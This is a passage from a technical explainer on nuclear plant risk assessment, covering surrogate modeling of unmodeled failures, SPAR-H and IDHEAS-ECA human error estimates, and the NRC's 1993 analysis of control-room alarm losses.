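In the generic Spanish model, general transients, the ordinary disturbances that shut a reactor down, occur 0.676 times a year and contribute 7.39E-6 to the CDF. *C* is the contribution divided by the frequency, or about 1.1E-5. If a lost function doubled the number of these transients for 30 days, ΔCDF would be 6.1E-7, which is Green. A steam generator tube rupture, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system, is much rarer but has a *C* of about 2.1E-3. One additional tube rupture adds about 190 times as much risk as one additional transient, so the result depends heavily on which initiating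 event's frequency the analyst raises.

**Tightening a success criterion.** A success criterion is the minimum equipment that the model requires for a job, such as one pump out of two. Suppose the automatic system at the invented plant consists of two pumps, each of which fails independently once in 100 demands, and either pump is enough. A damaged baffle then diverts part of the flow for 30 days, so that cooling the core takes both pumps. The model has no event for the baffle. An analyst could represent the damage in three ways:

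| Change to the model | Probability that the system fails | ΔCDF for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fail one pump | 0.01 | 8.1E-7 (Green) |
| Require both pumps | 0.0199 | 1.6E-6 (White) |
| Fail both pumps | 1 | 8.2E-5 (Yellow) |

Changing the model to require both pumps matches the damage. Modeling one pump as failed gives too low a figure, because the model still treats the other pump as sufficient by itself. Modeling both as failed gives an upper bound that is about 50 times too high.

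**Raising a component's failure probability.** This suits a function whose loss makes equipment less reliable without disabling it, such as ventilation that keeps a motor cool. If the probability rises from *p* to *kp*, then:

ΔCDF = Birnbaum importance × (*k* − 1) × *p* × (exposure time in years)

Evidence for *k* is hard to find. Analysts sometimes simply double the probability, but this has a limited effect. Birnbaum importance times *p* is the part of the baseline CDF that involves the event, so it cannot exceed the whole baseline. Doubling one probability therefore adds at most the baseline CDF times the exposure time. In the generic Spanish model, whose total CDF is 1.29E-5, doubling any one probability for 30 days cannot produce a ΔCDF above 1.06E-6, which is barely inside White.

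### Why separate results do not add up

A lost function may have supported several pieces of equipment, and the analyst then needs several surrogates. Adding the ΔCDFs calculated separately for each surrogate can give a total that is far too low, because each calculation assumes that the other equipment still works at its usual reliability. At the invented plant, losing the automatic system for 30 days gives a ΔCDF of 8.2E-5 and losing the backup gives 8.1E-6, for a sum of 9.0E-5. If both are out together, every disturbance leads to core damage and ΔCDF is 8.2E-3, which is 91 times the sum.

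The sensitivity tests by Meléndez and colleagues show the same effect in a realistic model. They calculated the probability of core damage after a loss of outside power, varying the time needed to restore the power and the availability of an additional diesel generator:

| Time to restore power | Diesel available | Diesel unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 hours | 1.63E-4 | 1.66E-4 |
| More than 5.2 hours | 6.35E-4 | 2.43E-3 |

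Taken separately, losing the diesel adds 3E-6 and the longer delay in restoring power adds 4.72E-4. Together they add 2.27E-3, nearly five times their sum. The batteries in the model last 5.2 hours, so the diesel matters most when power returns after they run out.

The sum can also be too high. If an automatic system needs both a sensor and a valve, losing both does no more harm than losing one. In general, the analyst should make all the changes in one run of the model. Separate results can be added only when the changes affect different sequences.

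If one of two identical pumps fails for an unknown reason, the other may have the same fault. If owners calculating repair times cannot establish the condition of the remaining components, the NRC staff want them to allow for a higher chance of shared failure. In the two-pump example, if the failure of one pump raised the other's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the ΔCDF from losing one pump would rise from 8.1E-7 to 4.1E-6, and the finding would change from Green to White.

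A surrogate complicates this judgment because the pump the analyst marks as failed was sound. The analyst has to ask whether the cause that disabled one pump's sensor could also have disabled the other's.

### When a surrogate gives an upper bound

A surrogate gives an upper bound on the added risk if it meets two conditions:

- It matters in every sequence in which the lost function matters.
- It does at least as much harm as the real loss in each of those sequences.

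If both conditions hold, the surrogate's total cannot be lower than the true total, as long as the model contains the relevant sequences and its other figures are correct. A surrogate that fails one condition might still give a high enough total by overstating the harm elsewhere, but the analyst would need to know the true risk to be sure.

Suppose the automatic system at the invented plant depends on a pressure sensor that the model omits, and the sensor is broken for 30 days. The analyst sets the automatic system to failed in the model and gets 8.2E-5, which is Yellow. If the sensor has no other function, the surrogate meets both conditions. But the surrogate may overstate the risk. If a second sensor would still start the system in nine disturbances out of ten, the true figure is 8.2E-6, which is White.

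Now suppose the same sensor also closes a valve after a pipe break. Such a break occurs once in 1,000 years and damages the core if the valve stays open. Failing the automatic system has no effect on that sequence, so the surrogate does not meet the requirement to cover every affected sequence. The pipe break adds 8.2E-5 over the 30 days, which brings the true total to 1.6E-4, a Red result. The analyst can correct this by also failing the valve in the same run.

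The surrogate can also be in the right sequence but understate the effect of the failure. If the sensor feeds the display that prompts the operators to start the backup, losing the sensor weakens both barriers. If the operators would never start the backup without the display, the true figure is 8.2E-3, a hundred times the surrogate's.

It can be hard to tell whether a surrogate meets the conditions, as a real omission shows. The generic Spanish model has no event for room cooler failure, but a version for one plant does. For the loss of outside power, the generic model gave a core damage probability of 1.66E-4 and the plant-specific model gave 3.32E-4. Herrero-Otero and colleagues attribute the difference to the coolers. In the plant-specific model's leading cut sets, an unavailable cooler appears where an unavailable diesel generator would otherwise be.

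An analyst with only the generic model might therefore model the loss of a cooler as the failure of a diesel. That would be a bound only if the cooler served only the diesel. Herrero-Otero and colleagues describe the cooler as a control room air-conditioning unit, and losing such a unit could also affect instruments and operators.

### Surrogates in repair times

Plant owners routinely use surrogates when they calculate how long a repair may take. A plant's licence sets a fixed completion time, known as a front stop, for restoring each piece of safety equipment or taking other action, such as shutting down the reactor. According to the NRC, the industry method NEI 06-09-A lets owners extend these times if they assess the risk and keep it within limits. Owners adopt the method through a standard licence change, TSTF-505. The NRC suspended its approval of an earlier version of TSTF-505 in 2016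 because of staff concerns, and owners now use Revision 2.

In simplified form, the calculation runs the severity formula backwards:

allowed time in years = limit on added core damage probability ÷ (CDF with the equipment out − baseline CDF)

If the limit were 1E-5, the invented plant could operate for 3.7 days without its automatic system or 37 days without its backup. An owner who used the backup as a stand-in for a failure that disabled the automatic system would allow ten times too long for the repair.

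In 2023, Entergy applied to use these calculated times at its River Bend plant in Louisiana. A table in the application listed licence requirements, with a surrogate for each function missing from the plant's PRA. Entergy's *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Adopt Risk Informed Completion Times TSTF-505* (2024) reproduces the NRC staff's questions about nine of the entries. The staff repeatedly asked Entergy to show that a surrogate was conservative or bounding, or to replace it.

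One entry concerned the pumps that supply the reactor with water from a storage tank. They switch to the suppression pool, a large pool inside the containment building, when the tank is too low or the pool is too high. The PRA included the low-tank signal but not the high-pool signal, and Entergy proposed using the low-tank signal as a surrogate. The staff could not see how the two were related, since a low tank threatens the pumps' water supply and a high pool appears to be a different problem. In effect, they doubted that the surrogate covers the right sequences.

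Another entry concerned controls that hold the reactor's relief valves open longer so that they don't open repeatedly and put repeated pressure loads on the plant. To represent the loss of these controls, Entergy proposed doubling the probability that a relief valve fails to close again. The staff could not see why this would be conservative or bounding. If each opening carries the same small chance of a valve sticking open, doubling the probability is right when the loss doubles the number of openings, but too low when it triples the number. Doubling the probability also leaves out any damage from the pressure loads.

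Entergy had stronger evidence for its surrogate for the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically. The system has four channels in two pairs, and at least one channel in each pair must respond. Entergy reduced a detailed model of the system to five events, one for each channel and one for a failure common to all of them. If any function in a channel is out of service, the simplified model treats the whole channel as failed. Entergy compared the two models' probabilities that the system fails:

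| Channels out of service | Simplified model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78E-6 | 3.77E-6 |
| A | 2.04E-4 | 5.07E-6 |
| A and B (one from each pair) | 4.04E-4 | 6.37E-6 |
| A and C (a whole pair) | 1 | 0.997 |

The simplified model's result is at least as high as the detailed model's in every case. With channel A out, it is 40 times as high, and the increase over baseline is about 150 times as large. This makes the calculated repair time shorter than necessary, but the programme is optional and an owner can keep the fixed time. In a severity rating, the same overstatement could raise a finding by two colours.

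The comparison is good evidence that the surrogate bounds the detailed model, though it cannot reveal anything both models leave out. The staff also questioned the detailed model's failure data, which came from 1984 to 1995. Entergy replied that the results were still conservative compared with newer data and that the NRC had already approved a consistent model for the Columbia plant.

Not every owner proposes a surrogate. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026) covers a new digital protection system at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. Four of the system's functions are missing from the PRA, and Constellation excluded them from the calculated completion times, so their fixed completion times still apply.

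A related industry programme sets the intervals between equipment tests. Under its guidance (NEI, 2007), owners check whether the PRA models the equipment and, if not, whether they can add it. If they can't, they do a qualitative or bounding analysis. A bounding analysis has to show an effect below 1E-7 a year on CDF, which is a tenth of the Green limit, and below 1E-8 a year on the frequency of large early releases. If the estimate is too high, the owner can try a different test interval.

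## Raising human error probabilities to represent a lost aid

Control room alarms, displays, written procedures and advice lower the risk of core damage only if operators respond by doing something useful, such as starting a backup pump. The usual surrogate for a lost aid is therefore a higher human error probability (HEP) for each action it supported. ΔCDF is then the rise in the HEP multiplied by the Birnbaum importance of the error and by the exposure time.

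The analyst has to estimate what the HEP would be without the aid, and operating records are little help because serious accidents are rare. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) explains that analysts instead rely on methods that combine expert judgment with limited data, some of it from simulator exercises.

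### Estimating the probability with SPAR-H

SPAR-H, the human reliability method that accompanies the NRC's SPAR models, uses a worksheet to estimate human error probabilities. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to fill it in when the analyst knows what happened at a particular plant.

The analyst first divides the operators' task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and action covers carrying out the decision. The nominal HEP, which applies under ordinary conditions, is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Most tasks involve both parts, so their nominal HEP is the sum, 0.011. Whaley and colleagues let the analyst leave out diagnosis only if the model has a separate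 event for it.

Instruments mainly support diagnosis, and controls mainly support action. If a lost alarm makes diagnosis 50 times more likely to fail, the human error probability rises from 0.011 to 0.501. An analyst who mistakenly applied the same factor to the action would get only 0.06.

Next, the analyst rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including alarms and displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a nominal rating. The 2005 SPAR-H manual gives these multipliers for diagnosis:

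| Condition | Factor | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed display is absent, broken or wrong | Ergonomics | Missing/misleading | 50 |
| Display is hard to see or use | Ergonomics | Poor | 10 |
| No procedure for the task | Procedures | Not available | 50 |
| Procedure lacks needed information | Procedures | Incomplete | 20 |
| Poor communication or supervision | Work processes | Poor | 2 |

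An alarm can be rated poor even if it still sounds. Whaley and colleagues describe control rooms with a single acknowledge circuit for all alarms, so an operator may clear one before recognizing it. They also mention alarms set for full power that go off needlessly at low power, distracting operators from the alarms that matter.

SPAR-H has no factor for advice. Whaley and colleagues put computer software under ergonomics, and communication and supervision under work processes. Losing a colleague's advice might therefore only double the diagnosis HEP, while losing software that gave the same advice could multiply it by 50. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to explain where the multipliers came from, because the manual does not do so clearly.

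Analysts adjust only the factors that significantly affect performance. They leave a factor at nominal if it has no significant effect or if they have too little information to judge, so the HEP is the same in both cases.

Each cause should count only once. A missing alarm may make an accident more stressful and complex, and leave less time to respond. The analyst should still adjust only the factor that best describes the problem, unless the others have separate causes.

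Finally, the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by all the multipliers. If the result is too high to be a probability, a correction brings it below 1:

HEP = *NP* / (*N*(*P* − 1) + 1)

Here *N* is the nominal HEP and *P* is the product of the multipliers. For example, an alarm might be missing (a multiplier of 50) during an accident that is, for unrelated reasons, highly stressful (2) and moderately complex (2). *P* is then 200, so the uncorrected diagnosis HEP would be 2. The correction reduces it to 0.67.

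Under the 2005 manual, analysts apply the correction when three or more factors are negative. The NRC's 2025 handbook has them apply it when the HEP approaches or exceeds 1. Under the older rule, a missing alarm and high stress gave an HEP of 1, but adding moderate complexity as a third negative factor lowered it to 0.67. The newer rule avoids this, but the NRC does not define "approaches". A missing alarm by itself gives an HEP of 0.5 without the correction and 0.34 with it.

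### An alarm lost for 30 days

At the invented plant, operators fail to start the backup with probability 0.01, and the Birnbaum importance of this error is 1E-4 a year. Suppose the alarm that normally alerts them to a failure of the automatic system is broken for 30 days. The table treats the plant's human error probability as diagnosis only. Including the action part would add 0.001 both before and after the alarm is lost, so it would not affect the difference.

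| Assumption about the operators | HEP without the alarm | ΔCDF for 30 days | Outage needed to reach White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays are poor | 0.1 | 7.4E-7 (Green) | 41 days |
| Displays are missing | 0.5 | 4.0E-6 (White) | 7.4 days |
| Certain to fail | 1 | 8.1E-6 (White) | 3.7 days |

For a 30-day outage, the finding changes from Green to White at an HEP of about 0.13, so the colour depends on whether the analyst rates the displays as poor or missing. Whaley and colleagues' definitions could support either rating. They include failed instruments under missing/misleading, which fits a dead alarm. But they also describe that rating as being for information unavailable from any source, which does not fit if a gauge still shows that the automatic system has stopped. The poor rating is for design problems, such as bad labels or an instrument that operators cannot see from their workstation.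 Having to notice a gauge without being prompted is similar, even if nothing is wrong with the design.

The analyst therefore needs to know what else would have alerted the crew, and how soon. Suppose operators check the gauge once an hour. If core damage would occur within 40 minutes, they might not look in time, and SPAR-H sets the HEP to 1 when the available time is inadequate. If they had ten hours, the hourly check would largely replace the alarm.

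Setting the HEP to 1 from the start avoids these judgments and gives the largest ΔCDF that the loss can cause through this one action. For the 30-day outage, it gives the same colour as 0.5. If the alarm had been out for only two hours, ΔCDF would be about 2.3E-8 even with an HEP of 1, so the finding would be Green and would not need a detailed study of the operators. The choice between 0.5 and 1 affects the colour only for outages between 3.7 and 7.4 days, where it separates Green from White, or between 37 and 74 days, where it separates White from Yellow.

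Analysts can also have trouble telling whether the ordinary HEP assumes a working alarm. The industry-average HEPs in SPAR models come from reviews by Idaho National Laboratory. According to the NRC, the models present them in SPAR-H format, but the laboratory did not use SPAR-H to derive them. The factor ratings listed for an HEP are therefore weak evidence of what the original estimate assumed.

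The choice of starting HEP can change the colour of the finding. If the plant's model gave an HEP of 0.002, multiplying it by 50 for a missing display would give 0.1 and a Green finding. Multiplying the SPAR-H nominal value of 0.01 by 50 would give 0.5 and a White finding. The second calculation uses SPAR-H correctly, because the method's multipliers apply to its own nominal values.

### IDHEAS-ECA

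The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes a newer method. The staff developed it partly because analysts had begun to study situations that the older methods didn't cover, such as shutdown accidents, external hazards and the use of portable emergency equipment. The NRC's commissioners had also asked for either a single human reliability method or guidance on when to use each one. Analysts rating a finding may still use either SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA.

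With IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst writes a timeline of the accident and identifies the critical tasks within each operator action. Each task can involve up to five functions:

- detecting a cue
- understanding the situation
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the decision
- coordinating with other teams

The analyst then rates the factors that affect each function, choosing from a list of 20. Three of the 20 set base probabilities: how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 act as weights. Missing information therefore changes the starting probability, whereas in SPAR-H it multiplies a fixed one. Display quality is a separate factor, so the analyst can distinguish absent information from information that is hard to read.

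IDHEAS-ECA also calculates the chance of running out of time separately:

HEP = 1 − (1 − probability that a function fails) × (1 − probability that time runs out)

A lost alarm can raise both probabilities, because operators may misunderstand the accident and also start responding late. For example, if the first probability were 0.3 and the second 0.2, the HEP would be 0.44. At the invented plant, 30 days without the alarm would then give a ΔCDF of 3.5E-6, which is White. Under SPAR-H's rule against double counting, the analyst would often have to choose between the two effects.

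### Actions that rely on the same alarm

An alarm may prompt more than one action. Suppose that operators at the invented plant who fail to start the backup can still save the core by opening a valve. The same alarm prompts both actions, and each has an HEP of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability of both errors is 1E-4.

Without the alarm, each HEP rises to 0.5 and the probability of both errors rises to 0.25. Over 30 days, ΔCDF is 2.1E-6, which makes the finding White. If the analyst raised only the first HEP, the joint probability would be 0.005 and ΔCDF would be 4.0E-8, which is about 50 times too low and would make the finding Green.

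Even 0.25 may be too low, because it assumes that failing at the first action does not make failing at the second more likely. Such dependence usually comes from a shared mistake about what is happening. If the operators believe the automatic system is working, they have no reason to start the backup or open the valve.

SPAR-H takes its five levels of dependence from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Each level has a formula for the chance of a second error after a first, where *N* is the second action's HEP by itself:

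| Dependence | HEP after a first error | Both errors, alarm working | Both errors, alarm lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1.0E-4 | 0.25 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6.0E-4 | 0.26 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 1.5E-3 | 0.29 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 5.1E-3 | 0.38 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The choice of dependence level can change the joint probability by a factor of 100 while the alarm works, but by at most a factor of two once the alarm is lost, because both HEPs are then already high. Finding every action that relied on the alarm therefore matters more for rating this loss than choosing the exact level of dependence.

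Analysts choose a level by considering whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether the crew receives new cues between them. Whaley and colleagues caution that THERP was designed for small steps within a task, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, where dependence is normal. They regard dependence between whole tasks as the exception and want analysts to give a psychological reason for assuming it.

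A shared alarm is one reason to treat human errors as dependent. Whaley and colleagues quote Spurgin, who wrote a 2009 textbook, as arguing that actions based on the same diagnosis of plant indications are likely to fail together. By 2025, the NRC's list of compelling reasons for dependence included reliance on the same cues or diagnosis, missing or misleading feedback, and masked symptoms.

Operators can correct a mistaken belief when new information arrives, when other people take over, or when enough time passes. According to the NRC, ten minutes may make no difference, but one or more shift changes may make a large one. If a lost alarm would have shown the crew that their first diagnosis was wrong, its loss can therefore increase the dependence between their actions, even when other cues prompt those actions.

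Analysts use IDHEAS-DEP, the NRC's companion method for dependence, to check pairs of actions for five kinds of connection: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location, and the same procedures. Closeness in time comes nearest to covering a shared alarm, because it includes cues that arrive close together.

### Minimum error probabilities

Multiplying several small HEPs can produce an implausibly low probability. Three independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each would occur together once in a million attempts. Whaley and colleagues compare such figures with the rate of fatal heart attacks among men aged 40 to 50, which is about 1E-6 per hour. At an HEP of 1E-6, causes that the method ignores, such as an operator's sudden death, may be as likely as the errors it includes.

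The NRC recommends a minimum HEP of 1E-5 for a single action. It says that having enough time does not guarantee success, since the crew at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes. An analyst can justify an HEP as low as 1E-6 only if the action is familiar and well practised, the crew has ample time, a low workload and numerous cues, and the procedures and training lead operators to check whether their response is working. An action that has lost its main alarm may no longer qualify for the lower value.

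The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice in human reliability analysis also suggested a minimum joint probability of about 1E-5 for all the human errors in an accident sequence. Whaley and colleagues consulted its authors and concluded that they mainly wanted analysts to check for dependence and did not intend a strict limit. But *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts have often treated the minimum as strict. For severity ratings, the NRC wants analysts to consult a specialist before using a lower joint probability.

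Presley and colleagues describe three reasons for a joint minimum. Without one, a computer may drop an important accident sequence because its calculated frequency is too low. The quality of dependence analysis also varies widely across the industry, so reviewers may not trust very low results. Finally, the methods leave out some known influences, such as safety culture, and presumably others that nobody has recognized.

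However, applying the minimum separately to every combination can count the same cause several times. Suppose an analyst raises the calculated probabilities of two combinations of errors from below 1E-5 to 1E-5 each, for a total of 2E-5. If the minimum mainly represents one event that would cause both, such as a crew member's heart attack, the total should be 1E-5. A uniform minimum also gives the same probability to an accident with two or three chances of recovery as to one with four or five.

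EPRI found no objective evidence behind any of the minimum values it reviewed, and said they reflected the judgments of those who proposed them. It also warned that the usual methods can overstate HEPs when conditions are nearly ideal. For example, after some accidents at a boiling-water reactor, operators have tens of hours to begin cooling the suppression pool. A typical HEP for failing to do so is about 1E-5, but the error can still contribute significantly to the calculated core damage frequency because the cooling equipment is so reliable.

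These minimums seldom affect an HEP without an alarm, which is usually far above them. But a joint minimum can hide the effect of losing the alarm. If a sequence requires four independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each, and losing an alarm raises one of those probabilities to 0.5, the joint probability rises from 1E-8 to 5E-7. A model with a strict minimum of 1E-5 would show no change.

The hidden increase is always less than 1E-5 times the frequency with which the operators face the situation. So for a single sequence, it can move a finding out of Green by itself only if they face the situation more often than once every ten years.

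### Errors of commission and false information

Raising an HEP makes the modeled operators more likely to omit a needed action, but it does not represent errors of commission, in which they do something harmful. Presley and colleagues explain that PRAs typically leave out such errors unless circumstances give a compelling reason to expect one, such as a fire that causes instruments and controls to operate spuriously. PRAs also generally assume that operators trust and follow their procedures.

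This makes an HEP of 1 less useful as an upper bound. Suppose a false reading at the invented plant led operators to switch off the working automatic system in one disturbance out of 100, and they saw no need to start the backup. That would add about 1E-3 a year to the CDF, or 8.2E-5 over 30 days. The finding would be Yellow, with about ten times the risk that the analyst calculated by setting the HEP for starting the backup to 1.

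SPAR-H gives missing and misleading displays the same rating and therefore the same multiplier. But a crew can see that a display is blank and that they need to look elsewhere. If the display shows a believable false reading, they have less reason to check other instruments and may even distrust the correct ones. Presley and colleagues list serious indication errors among the conditions that could sustain a crew's mistaken belief throughout an accident. In such a case, the analyst may need to treat several later actions as highly or completely dependent.

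An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing. Operators who know it is broken can check the gauge more often, but those who don't may take its silence to mean that all is well. SPAR-H has no separate rating for this, so the analyst has to split the exposure time at the point when the failure was noticed. Suppose the alarm at the invented plant was broken for 20 days before anyone noticed, with an HEP of 0.5, and the crew then made extra checks for ten days, with an HEP of 0.1. ΔCDF would be 2.9E-6 instead of 4.0E-6, which is still White.

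Some alarms also help prevent disturbances, for instance by warning that a tank is running low before the plant has to shut down. The HEP for an action after the shutdown does not include this benefit, so the analyst also has to raise the frequency of the initiating event in the same run of the model.

A lost alarm may do most of its harm in combination with other small problems. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved six to 12 small failures that were not significant individually but had a cumulative effect. PRAs generally leave out failures that only distract the crew, so the calculation can omit the situations in which operators most need an alarm to direct their attention.

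## Past cases: lost alarms and control room design

Between August 1991 and December 1992, four US reactors lost all their main control room annunciators, the panels of lights and sounds that alert operators to abnormal conditions. On the day of the fourth loss, the NRC's commissioners asked the staff whether any method could calculate the difference in operators' performance with and without alarms. The staff replied in June 1993 that they knew of none in use, but they estimated the risk using operating records and a surrogate. *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events* (Ibarra, 1993) sets out their data and calculations.

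### Four control rooms without alarms

The first loss was at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, on 13 August 1991. A transformer fault disturbed the plant's electrical system, and five identical backup power supplies for instruments and other equipment shut off together. The reactor shut down automatically. The crew lost every alarm, the display of control rod positions, the plant computers, and some communications and lighting. The owner declared a site area emergency, the second highest of four emergency classes, according to a notice the NRC (1991) issued six days later.

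The power supplies contained batteries that could have kept their control circuits running. *Staff Actions Resulting from the Investigation of the August 13, 1991, Incident* (Taylor, 1992) reports that the batteries were dead and that nobody had replaced them for several years. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains that the owner did not have to maintain or monitor the supplies to safety-grade standards because they served equipment outside the plant's safety-grade systems.

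The other three losses happened at full power in 1992:

- At Palo Verde 3 in May, an electrician dropped a wire from the alarm system onto a 480-volt circuit. The alarms failed at once and the computer alarms failed gradually. The owner reduced power to 70%, and the loss lasted about 70 hours.
- At Callaway in October, all the alarms failed at one in the morning without the operators' knowledge. They believed that the system was partly working. Engineers discovered the total failure two days later when they reviewed the plant's data.
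- At Salem 2 in December, operators typed a combination of keys that stopped a new digital alarm system from updating. Nobody noticed for about an hour and a half, and the crew then restored it within two minutes.

NRC investigators concluded that none of the losses seriously threatened safety, largely because the safety-related instruments or systems stayed available. They were more critical of the owners, who had not trained operators for a total loss of alarms and had classified or reported some of the events badly.

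The exposure time can also depend heavily on how failure is defined, as in the Callaway case. The staff's list of events records a total loss lasting 56 minutes, but the alarm system was not fully working until 25 hours after the first sign of trouble. If an analyst counted the whole period as a total loss, ΔCDF would be about 27 times as large.

### The operating record

The staff found 110 substantial losses of alarms or computers between January 1985 and March 1993. US reactors accumulated about 800 reactor-years in that time, so the rate was about 0.14 losses per reactor-year. The alarm losses lasted about two hours on average and the computer losses about four. Ibarra concluded that alarm systems were available more than 99% of the time.

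The two-hour average, taken over 36 events, probably leaves out Palo Verde. Palo Verde's 70-hour loss would account for 1.9 hours of that average by itself, so the other 35 events would have averaged only a few minutes. But the staff's list includes several alarm losses of more than five hours. With Palo Verde added, the average would be nearly four hours.

The rate is too high for alarms alone because many of the 110 events affected only computers, but it also leaves out some losses that owners did not have to report. Only 20 of the 110 appeared in licensee event reports, the formal reports that owners send to the NRC, and the staff believed that alarms failed more often than those reports suggested. Even if both the rate and the duration were twice as high, alarms would be out for only about an hour per reactor-year.

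Owners declared emergencies in 30 of the 110 events. Ibarra inferred from this that they did not consider most of the others significant. This is weak evidence, because the inspectors had found that owners classified such events inconsistently. For example, emergency plans referred to the loss of "most" alarms, and operators disagreed about what that meant until industry guidance set it at 75%.

The staff also read 319 reports of reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) from 1991 and 1992, looking for trips that operators could have prevented if the alarm panel had been working. They found none. If the reports are complete, such trips are unlikely to make up more than about 1% of all trips. This is useful evidence about whether lost alarms cause disturbances, but little evidence about how operators would handle an accident without alarms.

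### The staff's surrogate

For accidents, the staff used the models of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program to calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the failures that occurred. The models had no event for alarms, so the staff changed the probabilities that operators fail to recover equipment.

Analysts ran the models for reactor trips, losses of outside power and loss-of-coolant accidents. They varied the length of the alarm outage from 1 to 20 hours and raised the probabilities of failed recovery from their usual values to as high as 1. A probability of 1 meant that operators without alarms would neither start equipment nor restore failed equipment. The conditional core damage probability ranged from about 1E-10 to 1E-5.

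The highest result is ten times the ASP Program's threshold for a precursor, and as a ΔCDF it would fall at the boundary between White and Yellow. The range only covers losses of up to 20 hours. If the highest result is for a 20-hour loss and risk grows in proportion to time, a 70-hour loss like Palo Verde's would give about 3.5E-5, which is Yellow.

The staff then worked backward. They asked how much more likely core damage would have to be without alarms for accidents with the alarms out to contribute as much risk as ordinary accidents of the same kind.

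The calculation for losses of outside power went as follows. A plant lost outside power about 0.1 times a year, and the conditional core damage probability was 5E-4, so the ordinary risk was 5E-5 a year. Two such events in 800 reactor-years had coincided with a loss of alarms, which is 0.0025 a year. If *B* is the factor by which the missing alarms multiply the probability of core damage, the two risks are equal when:

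0.1 × 5E-4 = 0.0025 × 5E-4 × *B*

This gives *B* = 40. If missing alarms only doubled the probability, the total risk from losses of outside power would rise by 2.5%, or 1.25E-6 a year.

The staff treated trips the same way because a power failure can cause both a trip and a loss of alarms. They assumed that loss-of-coolant accidents were independent of alarm failures, so they multiplied the accident frequency by the fraction of the year that alarms were out.

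| Disturbance | Frequency per year | Conditional core damage probability | Frequency with alarms out | Factor for equal risk | Rise in risk if the probability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | 2 | 3E-7 | 0.005 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Loss of outside power | 0.1 | 5E-4 | 0.0025 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Loss-of-coolant accident | 0.01 | 1E-5 | 3.1E-7 | 32,000 | 0.003% |

Ibarra concluded that lost alarms add little to the risk of operating at power, mainly because dangerous disturbances are rare, alarm losses are rare, and many safety functions are automatic.

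### How far the conclusion holds

The conclusion is sound for loss-of-coolant accidents. Even if every such accident with the alarms out ended in core damage, the risk would be only 3.1E-7 a year. This result holds however operators behave, but it assumes that the accidents and the alarm failures are independent.

The case is weaker for losses of outside power. The staff had no evidence that the true factor was below 40, though 40 seems high. If SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for a missing display applied to the whole probability of core damage, missing alarms would add about 6.1E-5 a year, more than the ordinary risk from losing outside power.

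That figure is almost certainly too high, because the staff's factor multiplies every route to core damage, including those in which equipment fails and operators can do nothing. But even if operator errors made up only a tenth of the probability, a factor of 50 would still add about 6E-6 a year. The frequency is also uncertain because it rests on two events, and the true value could easily be three times as high.

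The staff's estimate also differs from a severity rating because it covers the average risk to the industry. Alarm losses are rare, which is a good reason to expect that average to be low. A severity rating applies to alarms that have already failed, so the rarity of such failures no longer matters.

If losses of outside power are independent of the alarm failure and occur at the usual rate, the staff's figures show that a two-hour loss of alarms would have to make core damage after a power failure about 89 times as likely for ΔCDF to exceed the Green limit. A 70-hour loss would have to make it only 3.5 times as likely. The average case is therefore probably Green, but the colour of a case as long as Palo Verde's depends on the human error estimate that the staff could not make.

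#### Other instruments and procedures

An NRC branch that specialized in instruments supported the staff's conclusion on different grounds. It described alarms as aids to operators and noted that other control room instruments supply the same information. It also said that emergency procedures do not require an alarm before operators act.

Ibarra added that alarms matter most during normal operation, when they help operators correct a small problem before it grows. After a trip, so many signals become abnormal at once that operators rely instead on safety-related instruments and a computer display of the plant's main safety parameters. If this is right, losing an alarm affects the frequency of disturbances more than operators' response to them, and modeling the loss as a higher probability of human error after a trip captures the wrong effect.

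Nine Mile Point 2 is a partial counterexample. The emergency procedures there relied on the control rod position display rather than on alarms, but the display failed along with the alarms. Because the crew could not use it to confirm the rod positions, they had to follow the procedures for a reactor that has failed to shut down. Taylor wrote that this gave them more tasks and limited how they could control water level and pressure. The pressure fell, and a pump injected water into the reactor unintentionally.

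The crew also had to work out which instruments they had lost, and they had not been trained for a total loss of alarms. Taylor's list of issues for review included whether losing instrument power placed an undue burden on operators at other plants, although the investigators had no specific basis for extending the concern to those plants.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that other instruments remain available only if the cause of the alarm failure leaves them working. A mistyped command at Salem affected the alarms but left the plant computer running, while a single short circuit at Palo Verde eventually disabled both. The staff found nine simultaneous losses of alarms and plant computers among the 110 events. An analyst who treats a loss of alarms as an isolated failure would underestimate the severity of such cases.

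#### Shutdown, false confidence and harmful actions

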